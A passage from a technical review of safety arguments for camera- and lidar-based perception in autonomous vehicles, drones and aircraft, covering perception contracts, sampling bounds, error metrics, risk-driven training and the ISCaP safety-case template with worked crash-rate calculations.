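In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues worked out a contract for a simulated electric vehicle that steers by camera. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and other software uses them to estimate the car's distance from the lane center and its angle to the lane. The car must stay within 2 meters of the lane center.

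The contract covers positions up to 1.2 meters from the center and angles up to 15 degrees. Hsieh and colleagues divided this range into a grid of cells and collected at least 300 simulated images for each cell. Regression on these images gave perception's typical output for each true position, including any consistent bias. An optimization program then searched for the output closest to the typical one that would make the car break the safety rule at its next step. Any output closer than that is safe, so this distance sets the permitted error for the cell. CBMC, a tool that checks programs written in C, confirmed that the steering code satisfies the rule for every permitted output.

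This method guarantees correctness from the start, but we must still measure how often LaneNet's real outputs fall within the limits. The three grids had 40, 80 and 160 cells. In several cells of the 160-cell grid, more than 90% of outputs were within the limits. Finer grids did better partly because the worst position in a cell sets the limit for the whole cell. Results also improved when the test images showed only two-lane roads instead of a mixture of two, four and six lanes.

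In other cells the permitted error shrank to almost nothing, even where the car was centered and pointing straight ahead, which is where Astorga and colleagues expect the most tolerance. To prove that the car never leaves its lane, Hsieh and colleagues used a stricter rule, which requires that its tracking error never grow from one step to the next. A perfectly centered car has no tracking error, so even a slight steering mistake breaks the rule. They consider this a minor problem because the car is in no danger there. But a car that keeps its lane well spends most of its time near the center, so the proof is missing for most of the drive. A complete safety case would need another argument for those cells.

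Even in the best cells, the proof holds only if the limits cover everything perception really does. Hsieh, Li and colleagues call this a "strong assumption" in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, the published version of the study.

### Automated landing, starting from the data

Li and colleagues worked in the opposite order for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. They fitted the contract to perception's actual errors, then checked whether those errors were small enough for a safe landing. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometers from touchdown. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and angles. To land safely, the aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink toward the runway. The procedure is:

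1. Sample many aircraft positions and lighting conditions, and record perception's output for each.
2. Use regression to find the typical output for each true position, and a related method, quantile regression, to find limits around it that contain a chosen share of the samples.
3. Compute every path that the aircraft could take if perception stays within those limits.
4. If every path stays inside the boxes, stop. If some paths leave them, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, discard the lighting conditions that cause the largest errors, and repeat. If at some point every path is outside its box, report a counterexample.

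The number of samples comes from a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a share p̂ of n independent samples falls within the limits. Then, with confidence 1 − δ, the true share p satisfies

> p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Li and colleagues wanted a true share of at least 90%, with a margin of 1 percentage point and δ = 0.1%. This takes about 34,500 samples, with at least 91% of them within the limits. They used 40,000, and after 12 rounds of refinement 92.4% were within the limits. The inequality strictly applies only to limits chosen before seeing the samples, and they derived theirs from the same samples. But 30 further simulated landings support the result. In these, 98.6% of the outputs were within the limits, and every landing met the safety requirement, although one strayed outside the computed paths.

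Eight of ten simulated landings failed in the discarded lighting conditions. These conditions were also hard to guess. At close to normal brightness, glare from the sun at certain angles washed out the key points on the runway. In much dimmer light, the sun at the same angles helped because it made up for the darkness. The safe part of the operational design domain therefore depends on sun angle as well as brightness, and a developer who defined it by intuition would probably have included the conditions with glare. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) develops this use of contracts further and adds images from Google Earth. Its contracts guarantee that the system is stable and converges toward its target, as well as staying within a safe region.

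For a drone flying through gates in fog and changing light, Li and colleagues had to lower the target from 90% to 70% because the drone's perception was so sensitive. After 23 refinements, the limits contained 72.4% of the samples. All 20 simulated flights in the approved conditions succeeded and 19 of the 20 outside them failed, so the method evidently separated good conditions from bad ones. But perception violated the contract in more than a quarter of the samples, so the successful flights are better evidence of safety than the proof is.

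### Working back from a measurement

A contract gives the set of measurements that a true state could produce. A moving vehicle has only a measurement, so it needs the set of true states that could have produced it. In the following example, the checker calculates from a measured gap of 45.8 meters that the true gap is between 42.8 and 48.8 meters, and it uses the lower bound.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a small neural network to produce such a set, whose size varies from one measurement to the next. They tested it on a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors within 5 centimeters of the pad's center in each horizontal direction. Most of the error arose because the camera images lagged slightly behind the system that tracked the quadcopter's own position. They trained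 the network on 5,000 measurements with known true positions. For each measurement, it outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the pad. Training penalized ellipsoids that missed the pad, but also large ones, because an ellipsoid the size of the room would always contain the pad without helping the quadcopter locate it.

If the ellipsoid was small enough, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise it flew as far as the ellipsoid's edge and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, but failed in nine of ten when the same procedure used a tiny ellipsoid around every measurement, which amounts to trusting the camera completely. A car at highway speed can slow down while its measurements are uncertain, although it can't hover and measure again.

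The ellipsoid missed the true position in only 0.19% of test measurements. Sun and colleagues then increased the lag by lengthening the queue of camera images waiting to be processed from one to five. The ellipsoid then missed 11.05% of the time, even though the camera and network were unchanged. A contract therefore covers a particular configuration of the whole system, and a routine software update that changes the timing could break it.

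### Driving for the riskiest possibility

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, September 2026) applied the same idea to cars. A simulated car has to follow another vehicle and stay in its lane. For each measurement, a neural network outputs a set of possible true states. The software picks the riskiest, for instance the one with the shortest gap to the vehicle ahead, and passes it to the controller as if it were the true state.

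The researchers tested three controllers on three roads in six kinds of weather, for a total of 54 runs. Every run was safe with perfect perception, but with real detectors only the nine runs in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The controllers already used the RSS formula for emergency braking, but with distances from the same faulty perception. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe, and all nine clear-weather runs stayed safe. It lengthened the corrected trips by only 2.8% on average, so the car wasn't simply driving very slowly. The researchers chose the bad weather because it caused failures, and the detectors, YOLOv8 and LaneNet, are several years old, so the 45 failures are weak evidence about current systems.

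Miao and colleagues prove that the correction always works if the true state is in the proposed set and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second assumption is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead, because braking hard enough for a short gap is also enough for a longer one. It is more doubtful for steering, because a car that may be left or right of the lane center would need opposite corrections in the two cases.

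The first assumption did not hold in any of the 12 remaining failures. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the correction made only 73% of the unsafe runs safe. Each run includes many measurements, and it can fail if the set does not contain the true state at a critical moment.

### Half a proof

Every contract described so far has the same weakness. The proof shows that the car is safe if its perception stays within the contract's limits, but whether it does is estimated from samples. If a car's camera took ten images a second and its perception stayed within the limits 92.4% of the time, perception would break the contract about once every 1.3 seconds. Most of those errors would do no harm, because the car would correct them with the next image. But the proof doesn't apply to that car, because it covers only systems that stay within the limits at every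 step.

Demonstrating higher conformance takes much more data. Under Hoeffding's inequality, shrinking the margin from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the number of samples by 10,000, to about 345 million. If perception never breaks the contract during the test, the formula for failure-free test miles requires far fewer. About 69,000 samples without a violation show, with 99.9% confidence, that fewer than one in 10,000 outputs breaks it. The samples must be independent, but consecutive images from one drive are nearly identical. The samples must also come from the conditions in which the car will drive. Li and colleagues list this second requirement among the limits of their method, since the test data would no longer support the estimate if conditions shifted after release.

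*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step to deal with this. It builds a model of perception from samples and derives a safety guarantee, then checks the guarantee against a separate deployment setting. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) try to avoid using samples by describing mathematically how an image changes as the camera moves, which lets them compute limits on where the system can go. They have shown this on benchmark control problems, but a street full of people, vehicles and reflections would be far harder to describe.

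Stating the requirement on perception still improves on common practice. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of published safety guarantees, finds that many seem to assume accurate sensing without mentioning it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that developers give contracts version numbers and update them along with the network, its training data and the operational design domain. If the developer retrains the network but leaves the contract's limits unchanged, the safety proof still holds, and the developer only needs to repeat the conformance tests.

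### Missing and invented objects

Errors in distance, speed and angle are easy to express in a contract, and the studies above mostly deal with these. But perception can also miss the car ahead, and then there is no measured gap to compare with the true one. The developer could count a missed car as one at the limit of the sensors' range, say 150 meters away. If the car is really 40 meters away, the error is 110 meters, and no usable safety margin could allow for that.

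The calculation can treat a short miss as a delay. If the contract requires that perception never lose the car ahead for more than 0.3 seconds, the checker can add this to the response time, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. The required gap then grows from 40.4 to 50.0 meters, even with perfect measurements the rest of the time. A miss of several seconds would require a gap too long for normal traffic, and no gap is long enough if perception never detects the vehicle.

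Another approach is to design the controller for perception that sometimes fails. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models three kinds of error together. Perception switches at random between detecting and missing the car ahead, each measurement contains random noise, and there may be a bias that changes over time but stays below a fixed limit. The controller has one setting for normal operation and another for misses, when it knows only the relative speed. Given the probabilities of these switches, the designer can use a set of matrix inequalities to check whether the average squared error in the car's position and speed will stay bounded.

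In their simulations, perception missed the car ahead about 40% of the time. Over 200 trials, both of their controllers kept clear of it, while the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used car-following method, entered the collision zone. A companion paper, *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025), leaves out the bias and makes the lead car speed up and slow down unpredictably. When perception missed the car about 43% of the time, three other controllers could no longer hold a steady distance and collisions occurred, while the new controller remained stable.

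The misses are brief, which makes these miss rates less severe than they sound. The probabilities in the simulations imply an average of about 0.03 seconds per miss in the first paper and 0.25 seconds in the second. Both designs assume the car still has a relative speed estimate during a miss, which it wouldn't have for a vehicle it had never detected. As acknowledged in the companion paper, its design takes the miss rates as known in advance, although they may change with weather, traffic and light.

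A limit on the average squared error is also weaker than a guarantee against collisions. Suppose the car aims for a gap of 5 meters and the average squared error in the gap is at most 1 square meter. Then the chance that the error reaches 5 meters, enough to close the gap, is at most 1 in 25 at any given moment. The real chance may be far lower, but the limit doesn't prove that.

Neither paper models phantom objects, which perception reports but which aren't there. The following-distance calculation treats a phantom car as harmless, but braking for one can cause a crash, as in the earlier freeway example. A contract would therefore need a separate limit on how often and for how long perception may report phantom objects, and the correctness proof would have to include the vehicle behind.

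## How often perception may make a dangerous error

Every detector violates its contract in some frames, and no safety margin can allow for a car that goes undetected for several seconds. The developer therefore has to show that such errors are rare enough. Detection benchmarks measure how often a detector is right, but they don't show how often it makes a dangerous error, because they treat all errors alike and most errors can't cause a crash.

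### What average scores leave out

The most common score for object detectors is mean average precision (mAP). A detector attaches a confidence to every object it reports, and the developer sets the threshold for accepting a report. Raising that threshold reduces phantom objects but increases misses. Average precision summarizes this tradeoff for one type of object, such as pedestrians, and mAP is the mean over all types. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which comes from a public dataset of recorded drives, combines mAP with the average errors in properties such as position, size and speed.

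Neither score depends on what the car was about to do. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a parked car 50 meters away in the next lane counts against a detector as much as missing a car 10 meters straight ahead. They propose measuring a missed object by the hardest braking the car would have needed to avoid it, and a phantom object by the total speed the car would have lost by braking for it.

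In tests of three perception systems on two public datasets, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. The systems also ranked differently when errors were judged by their effect on driving instead of their number. On nuScenes, one system produced 40,172 phantom cars and another produced 36,239, but the second system's phantoms lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more unnecessary slowing. One phantom stayed about 20 meters ahead of the self-driving car for 19 seconds.

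The remaining errors aren't all dangerous either. Kaul and colleagues' filter keeps any object that could physically reach the self-driving car, regardless of lanes or road layout. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were not in the self-driving car's path, and were typically more than 20 meters to the side. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using their scores to find errors worth investigating, and say the scores are unsuitable for safety certification.

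*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how well different scores predict the collision rate of a simulated car. The correlation was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for the paper's own score, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The paper's score favors predicted boxes that cover the whole object as seen from the car and don't place it too far away. If two boxes misplace a truck by the same distance, the one that puts it too close scores better. Other proposals have the same aim. *EPSM* (2025) scores errors about objects and lanes together, and *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) leaves out objects that are hidden from view.

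Such scores help a developer choose the safer of two detectors. But a safety case needs a probability of crashing, which even a score perfectly correlated with safety doesn't provide.

### Judging an error by the action it leads to

As described earlier, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define accuracy for ride comfort by how much an error worsens the car's choice of action. They call a sensing system that meets this definition "probably approximately correct" (PAC), a term from learning theory. Let s be the true situation and ŝ the model of it. Q(s, a) is the planner's score for action a in situation s, and π(s) is the action with the highest score. For a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ, the definition requires

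> P[ Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Both scores are calculated from the true situation. The left score is for the action the planner chose from the model, and the right score is for the action it would have chosen with perfect perception. If perception misses a car parked on a side street but the planner chooses the same action, the two scores are equal despite the error. The developer can also set several pairs of ε and δ, for instance to allow a slightly worse action in one scene in a hundred but a much worse action in only one scene in ten million.

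Checking this directly means running the planner on both versions of every recorded scene. The paper offers a shortcut for planners whose scores change by at most L times the measurement error. That error must be measured in units that matter for driving, with sideways position in lane widths and distance along the road in percentages. In the earlier example of a stopped vehicle 150 meters away, the 5-meter sideways error is less than 3.5% of the distance but 1.4 times the width of a 3.5-meter lane.

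According to the paper, keeping the measurement error below ε/L keeps the loss below ε. But the limit should be half that, ε/(2L). An error of ε/L can lower the best action's score by ε and raise a worse action's score by ε, so the planner may choose an action that is worse by 2ε.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count only two kinds of sensing error as relevant to safety: classifying a dangerous situation as safe, and classifying a safe one as dangerous. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, applies the same test using RSS. Weast doesn't count it as a failure if perception misses an object 50 meters off the side of the road, because RSS would have required the same response either way.

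Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want dangerous errors to occur less than once in a billion hours. They propose three sensing systems that vote, each of which makes either kind of error with probability at most p per hour. If two systems fail together at most c times as often as they would if their failures were independent, the probability of a dangerous error is at most 6cp² per hour. With c = 1, the target allows each system to fail about once in 77,000 hours, a rate that a developer can hope to test. With c = 100, it allows each system to fail only once in 775,000 hours.

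But a developer can learn little about c from such a test. If the systems always failed together, once in 77,000 hours, a developer who recorded 100,000 hours would still have about a 27% chance of seeing no joint failure. The argument for a small c therefore depends on how the sensors work. For example, snow may make a camera miss objects but make a lidar report objects that aren't there.

The PAC definition also treats each frame separately, and extending it to several frames is the hardest part where crashes are concerned. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that missing a vehicle 100 meters ahead for a tenth of a second makes no noticeable difference to the ride. They call the extension conceptually straightforward but leave it out because it is more technical.

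### Training perception to avoid the costly errors

A developer can also use the cost of an error while training perception. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, define a risk function ρ(s, e), which estimates how badly things will go if perception makes error e in situation s. They calculate it as follows:

1. Choose a cost that reflects danger, such as how close the system comes to breaking its safety rule.
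2. Assume a probability distribution for perception's later errors.
3. Starting from s with error e, work out the distribution of the total future cost when the existing controller acts on what it perceives.
4. Take the average over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%. This average is called the conditional value at risk.

Averaging only the worst outcomes makes the estimate cautious, which is useful because the developer doesn't yet know what errors the finished system will make. Training then penalizes each error by its ordinary size plus a multiple of its risk.

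The simplest test uses a simulated pendulum that a controller has to keep upright using camera images. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians (11 degrees) to one side. If perception reports 0.4, the controller pushes it back toward upright. If perception reports 0, the controller does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Ordinary training penalizes these errors equally because they are the same size, but the second is much riskier. The pendulum stayed up for an average of 234 out of 500 time steps with ordinary training, and 492 with the risk penalty.

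Corso and colleagues also use the risk function to decide which training images to collect. They favor situations where the worst perception error would lead to much more harm than perfect perception would. A pendulum that is certain to fall gets little weight, because perfect perception couldn't save it. With 50 training examples, this choice raised the average from 152 steps to 500, the maximum, which every trial reached.

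In a more realistic simulation, an aircraft used a camera to detect other aircraft and climbed or descended to avoid them. The two methods reduced its collision risk by up to 37%. Nobody has shown that a car would benefit as much. The calculation would also be harder for a car, because Corso and colleagues divide the possible situations into a grid. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that even ten values for each of the six numbers describing another vehicle give a million combinations for one vehicle and a trillion for two. The risk function also depends on the controller, so the developer has to recalculate it after changing the planner.

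### From a misperception to a crash

Training of this kind makes perception safer, but the safety case still has to connect a detector's error rate with the vehicle's crash rate. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that earlier work lacked this connection. They cite the safety-case templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, which include the example claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The templates don't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

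Salay and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker Denso, fill this gap with a template called ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception). Its basic unit is the hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would make the car do something dangerous. For example, if the car is waiting to turn left and perception misses an approaching vehicle for long enough, the planner will turn in front of that vehicle.

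For each pattern, let H be the scenario and M the occurrence of one of the error sequences. The probability of a crash is then

> P(crash from this pattern) = P(H) × P(M | H) × P(crash | H and M)

The first factor is how often the scenario occurs (exposure), the second is the misperception rate, and the third is the crash rate after those errors. Only the second depends much on the detector. The developer adds up the results for all patterns, which fits the additive bound on the whole vehicle's risk.

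The total is valid only if nothing important is missing, so ISCaP requires two more claims. The first is that perception can cause a crash in the scenario only through the listed error sequences. The second is that crashes outside all the listed patterns are rare enough. Salay and colleagues suggest a US government list of scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, as a starting point for the second claim. They note that this assumes self-driving cars crash in the same situations as human drivers. That assumption is questionable for phantom objects, because people seldom brake hard for a pedestrian who isn't there.

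Perception makes more errors in some conditions than in others, so ISCaP divides the misperception rate by conditions such as rain, low light or an unusually shaped vehicle:

> P(M | H) = Σ P(M | H and condition) × P(condition | H)

Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and perception makes the dangerous errors in one approach in 1,000 when it is raining and one in 100,000 when it is dry. The overall rate is about 1.1 in 10,000, and more than 90% of those errors happen in rain. The second probability in the formula, here the probability of rain, has to be specific to the scenario. When the car is braking on a slippery road, it may be raining 30% of the time instead of 10%, which raises the overall rate to about 3.1 in 10,000.

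At the bottom of the argument is a number that a developer can measure on single frames. Let x be a frame of sensor data, y its ground truth and C(x) the detector's output. F(y) is the set of outputs that contain the dangerous error, such as missing the car ahead. On N test frames from the right scenario and conditions, the measured error rate is

> m = (1/N) × (number of frames in which C(x) ∈ F(y))

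The symbol ∈ means "is in." One text version of the paper has the opposite symbol, ∉, which would count the frames without the dangerous error. But according to the paper, the metric counts only hazardous misperceptions, and the reported miss rate of about 5% also makes sense only with ∈.

If the developer retrains the detector, they need to remeasure only these frame-level rates, and the rest of the argument can stay the same. The developer can also work backward from an acceptable crash rate to find how often the detector may fail in each pattern.

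### From single frames to sequences

A single missed frame rarely causes a crash. Weast asks whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 frames out of 60 has failed. The answer depends on how the misses are grouped, which the average error rate doesn't show.

Suppose a detector misses the car ahead in 1% of frames, and five misses in a row would be dangerous. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing the car in all of five given frames would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But if the detector misses one car in a hundred completely and detects the others in every frame, the chance is one in a hundred. The table shows some cases in between, all with a 1% error rate for single frames.

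| Chance of a miss right after another miss | Chance of missing all five frames |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 50% | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% | 7 × 10⁻³ |
| 100% (the miss persists) | 10⁻² |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of a hundred million. Even a moderate tendency for misses to continue accounts for most of that difference, since the 50% row is within a factor of 16 of the worst case.

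Whether an error persists from one frame to the next depends on its cause. Salay and colleagues suggest that errors caused by raindrops or snowflakes may be independent, because the drops are in different places in each frame. But if the detector misplaces a car because the car has reflective paint, the error may persist, because the paint will still be there in the next frame. ISCaP therefore lets the developer use a different formula for each condition to get from errors in single frames to errors in sequences of frames.

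### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues tested the template on one pattern, in which the car fails to stop for a stationary car ahead. Their detector was PointPillars, which finds objects in lidar data at ten frames a second. They used the driving conditions of KITTI, a public dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, on clear summer days.

In the worst case, perception can miss the stationary car for at most about 0.48 seconds before a crash becomes unavoidable. The moving car travels at up to 11.11 m/s (25 miles per hour). It normally brakes at 2.01 m/s² and stops 4 meters short of the stationary car, but it can brake at 2.86 m/s² in an emergency. The worst case begins when it is 19.65 meters away and has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. It then stops braking and accelerates instead. After 0.48 seconds it is moving at 9.4 m/s with about 15.5 meters left, which is almost exactly the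 distance it needs for an emergency stop.

At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is about five frames. The tracker keeps an object in the world model until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. The detector therefore has to miss the car at least 14 times during the approach, which lasts up to 55 frames. Salay and colleagues cautiously assume that any 14 misses are dangerous, even if scattered, and that all such cases end in a crash.

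They then measured the miss rate separately for ordinary scenes and crowded ones, which they defined as scenes with more than ten objects within 40 meters. To get from frames to approaches, they assumed independent misses and used the binomial formula for at least 14 misses in 55 frames:

> P(M | H) ≤ Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

Here p is the miss rate per frame, and C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose the k missed frames from 55. The upper bounds in the table are at 99% confidence.

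| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all scenes, upper bound | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate per frame, upper bound | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in an approach | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Contribution to the total | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is about one dangerous approach in 10,000. To estimate exposure, Salay and colleagues assumed that the scenario occurs at every intersection and that intersections are 500 meters apart. The car covers 1.11 meters per frame, so about one frame in 450 ends such an approach. Multiplying the one in 10,000 by the one in 450 gives a final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

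That number is the probability for each tenth of a second. An hour has 36,000 such intervals, so the bound allows about one crash in 125 hours of driving for this pattern alone. By Shashua's figure, human drivers have an accident with injuries about once in 50,000 hours. The car may crash less often than the upper bound allows, but a developer couldn't use this bound to argue that the car is safe.

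Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the total. Salay and colleagues chose them because they expected more misses there, but the detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowded scenes than in ordinary ones. The upper bound for crowded scenes is higher only because they had just 67 crowded frames. If the measured rates were exactly right, the total would fall from one dangerous approach in 10,000 to about one in 1.7 million. The easiest way to improve this safety case would therefore be to collect more crowded frames before changing the detector.

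### Two ways the bound can be too low

Salay and colleagues calculate their upper bounds with a common approximation, which they recommend for more than 30 frames. They add 2.58 × √(m(1 − m)/N) to the measured error rate m, where N is the number of frames. If the detector makes no errors in the test, m and the added margin are both zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of zero, even though 31 frames without an error can't prove that the detector never fails.

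An exact bound avoids this. If N independent frames contain no error, the true error rate is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence. This is the formula for failure-free test miles, with frames in place of miles. For 67 frames, the bound is about 4.5%.

The approximation is also poor when there are only a few errors. The detector missed the car in three of the 67 crowded frames. The approximation puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 11.0%, but the exact bound at the same confidence level is 15.4%. The chance of at least 14 misses rises steeply with the miss rate, so this correction raises it from 0.2% to 3.6%. This change alone moves the bound for the whole case study from one crash in 125 hours to one in 8.

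The assumption of independent misses could matter even more. Suppose one stationary car in 1,000 has a shape that PointPillars never recognizes. This would raise the overall miss rate by about 0.1 percentage points, too little for a test on 1,479 frames to detect. But the self-driving car would fail to stop in at least one approach in 1,000, ten times the published bound. Engineers call such an error a systemic fault because it affects a whole class of inputs and persists from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that unusual cars need a different formula.

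The published bound partly offsets this by counting scattered misses as dangerous. If misses were independent, at the upper-bound rate of 6.7%, the chance of 14 in a row during an approach would be about 10⁻¹⁵, which is not a credible figure for a real detector. Including the scattered misses makes the published bound billions of times higher, but nobody knows whether that is enough to cover the persistent ones.

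A developer can avoid the assumption by testing whole approaches instead of frames. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one approach in 10,000 has a dangerous sequence of misses, the developer would need about 30,000 separate approaches with no such sequence. These would have to involve different vehicles, because repeated recordings of the same hatchback don't show how well the system detects an unusual trailer.

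### Perception and planner failures together

ISCaP assumes that everything except perception works as designed. Two studies by researchers at City, University of London, and Intel drop this assumption and simulate failures both in perception and in the rest of the car over thousands of hours. The first, *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), describes driving as ordinary periods interrupted at random by hazards, such as a car ahead that brakes. Perception either detects the hazard immediately or misses it for a while, and the car may crash in either case. The study concludes that perception can be less reliable than the whole car must be, because most errors occur when there is no hazard. The exposure factor in ISCaP has the same effect.

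Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, extend the model to eight conditions, defined by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is traveling above 15 m/s, and whether it is braking for a hazard. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often a car moves between these conditions. An overlooked hazard goes undetected for about 0.8 to 2.9 seconds on average, depending on the condition. A crash counts as serious if the car was traveling faster than 15 m/s.

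The table shows the chance of a crash within 9,100 hours, just over a year of nonstop driving. The planner's failure rate covers the planner and its safety monitor together and applies when perception has detected the hazard in time.

| What can fail | Hazards overlooked | Planner failure rate | Serious crash | Minor crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, with a risk of crashing after late detection | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
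| Planner only | None | 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% | 2% |
| Both | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.8% | 3% |
| Both, with a more reliable planner | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.6% | 1% |

Popov and colleagues conclude that the planner's reliability has the dominant effect on safety. However, the simulations don't show that the first claim in the safety case, an accurate model, matters less than the second. One column of failure rates gives a probability for each hazard and the other gives a rate over time, so a value of 10⁻³ in one can't be compared with 10⁻⁵ in the other.

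The first row also depends on the favorable assumption that the car never crashes while overlooking a hazard. In that row, the car can crash only after detecting the hazard late, and even then it rarely does. If the car met ten hazards an hour, for example, it would overlook about 91 of them in 9,100 hours. A total crash chance of 0.22% would then mean that only about one overlooked hazard in 40,000 ended in a crash.

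Another set of simulations varied both failure rates, and the results fell into two groups. The paper attributes this split to the planner, but the group with the less reliable planner also had less reliable perception, so comparing the groups can't separate the two effects. Within the group with the more reliable planner, a tenfold change in the share of overlooked hazards made no visible difference. These simulations also did not allow a crash while the hazard was overlooked. The only simulations that allowed such a crash produced the two table rows in which perception and the planner can fail.

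The model is more useful for comparing perception errors across driving conditions. An overlooked hazard added most to the risk of a serious crash when the car was driving fast between intersections, so Popov and colleagues recommend improving perception there first. They consider even their miss rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 very optimistic for current perception. Because some of the model's inputs are guesses, they present it as a way to divide an allowed failure rate among the car's components early in design.

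The least certain input is the probability that a missed hazard leads to a crash. Salay and colleagues set it to 1 for errors that last long enough, while the example of ten hazards an hour implies about one in 40,000. The true value depends on how long the miss lasts and how much room the car has. A developer can estimate it, as Salay and colleagues suggest, by inserting misses into simulated drives and counting how many end in a crash.

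## Testing the model's accuracy before release

To estimate how often misperceptions will cause crashes, a developer first has to measure how often perception goes wrong. Developers usually record real drives, run the perception software on the recordings, and compare its output with what was on the road. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, concluded that nobody had yet settled how to do this well enough for a safety case.

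### From a recorded drive to an error rate

Suppose the developer wants to know how often perception misses a pedestrian crossing the road at night. The test has five steps:

1. **Choose scenes.** The developer lists the conditions in the ODD that could matter, such as rain, weak street lighting and dark clothing, and gathers recordings that cover them.
2. **Obtain ground truth.** People or instruments establish where the pedestrian was at each moment.
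3. **Run perception.** The software processes the stored sensor data as if the car were driving.
4. **Match the output to the truth.** A program pairs each reported object with a real one. A real object without a partner is a miss, and a report without a partner is a phantom.
5. **Score the differences,** giving most weight to errors that could cause a crash.

Public roads provide varied test scenes cheaply, but the developer can't control what happens there. Engineers can stage the exact scene they want on a proving ground, but this is expensive, and the artificial rain may not be realistic. Neither source covers every condition. Hoss and colleagues warn that a slight change in the weather can abruptly change a network's output, so a detector that passes in light rain and in heavy rain may still fail in between.

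The developer must also keep the test recordings out of the training data and avoid reusing the same test too often. If engineers adjust the software after every poor score, they gradually fit it to that test, even though the network never trained on it.

The matching rule can determine whether a detection counts as correct. Suppose a car is 4.5 meters long and perception reports a box of the right size and angle, but 1 meter too far ahead. The reported and true boxes share 3.5 meters of a combined length of 5.5 meters, an overlap of 64%. The KITTI benchmark requires 70% for cars, so the box would count as one miss and one phantom. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar detection, requires 50%, so the same box would count as correct. The nuScenes benchmark uses the distance between the boxes' centers. For a safety case, the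 perception contract is a better guide than any of these rules. For example, if the planner's margin allows for an error of 3 meters, a box that is 1 meter off doesn't count as a miss.

### Errors in the ground truth

Nobody has a perfect description of a street to compare the world model with. Usually, people label the objects in the same images and lidar scans that the perception software receives, with help from programs that can also use later frames of the recording. This needs no extra equipment. But if a van hides a child from the car's sensors, she will be missing from both the labels and the world model, and the test will show no error. A drone overhead could record her, unless a tree or a bridge is in the way. Satellite receivers accurate to within a few centimeters can locate a test vehicle, but ordinary traffic doesn't carry them.

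Labelers also overlook objects in plain view. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four public datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object's type. In KITTI, the number of labeled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Experts who checked a sample of the images found that the original labels had missed 41.5% of the visible objects.

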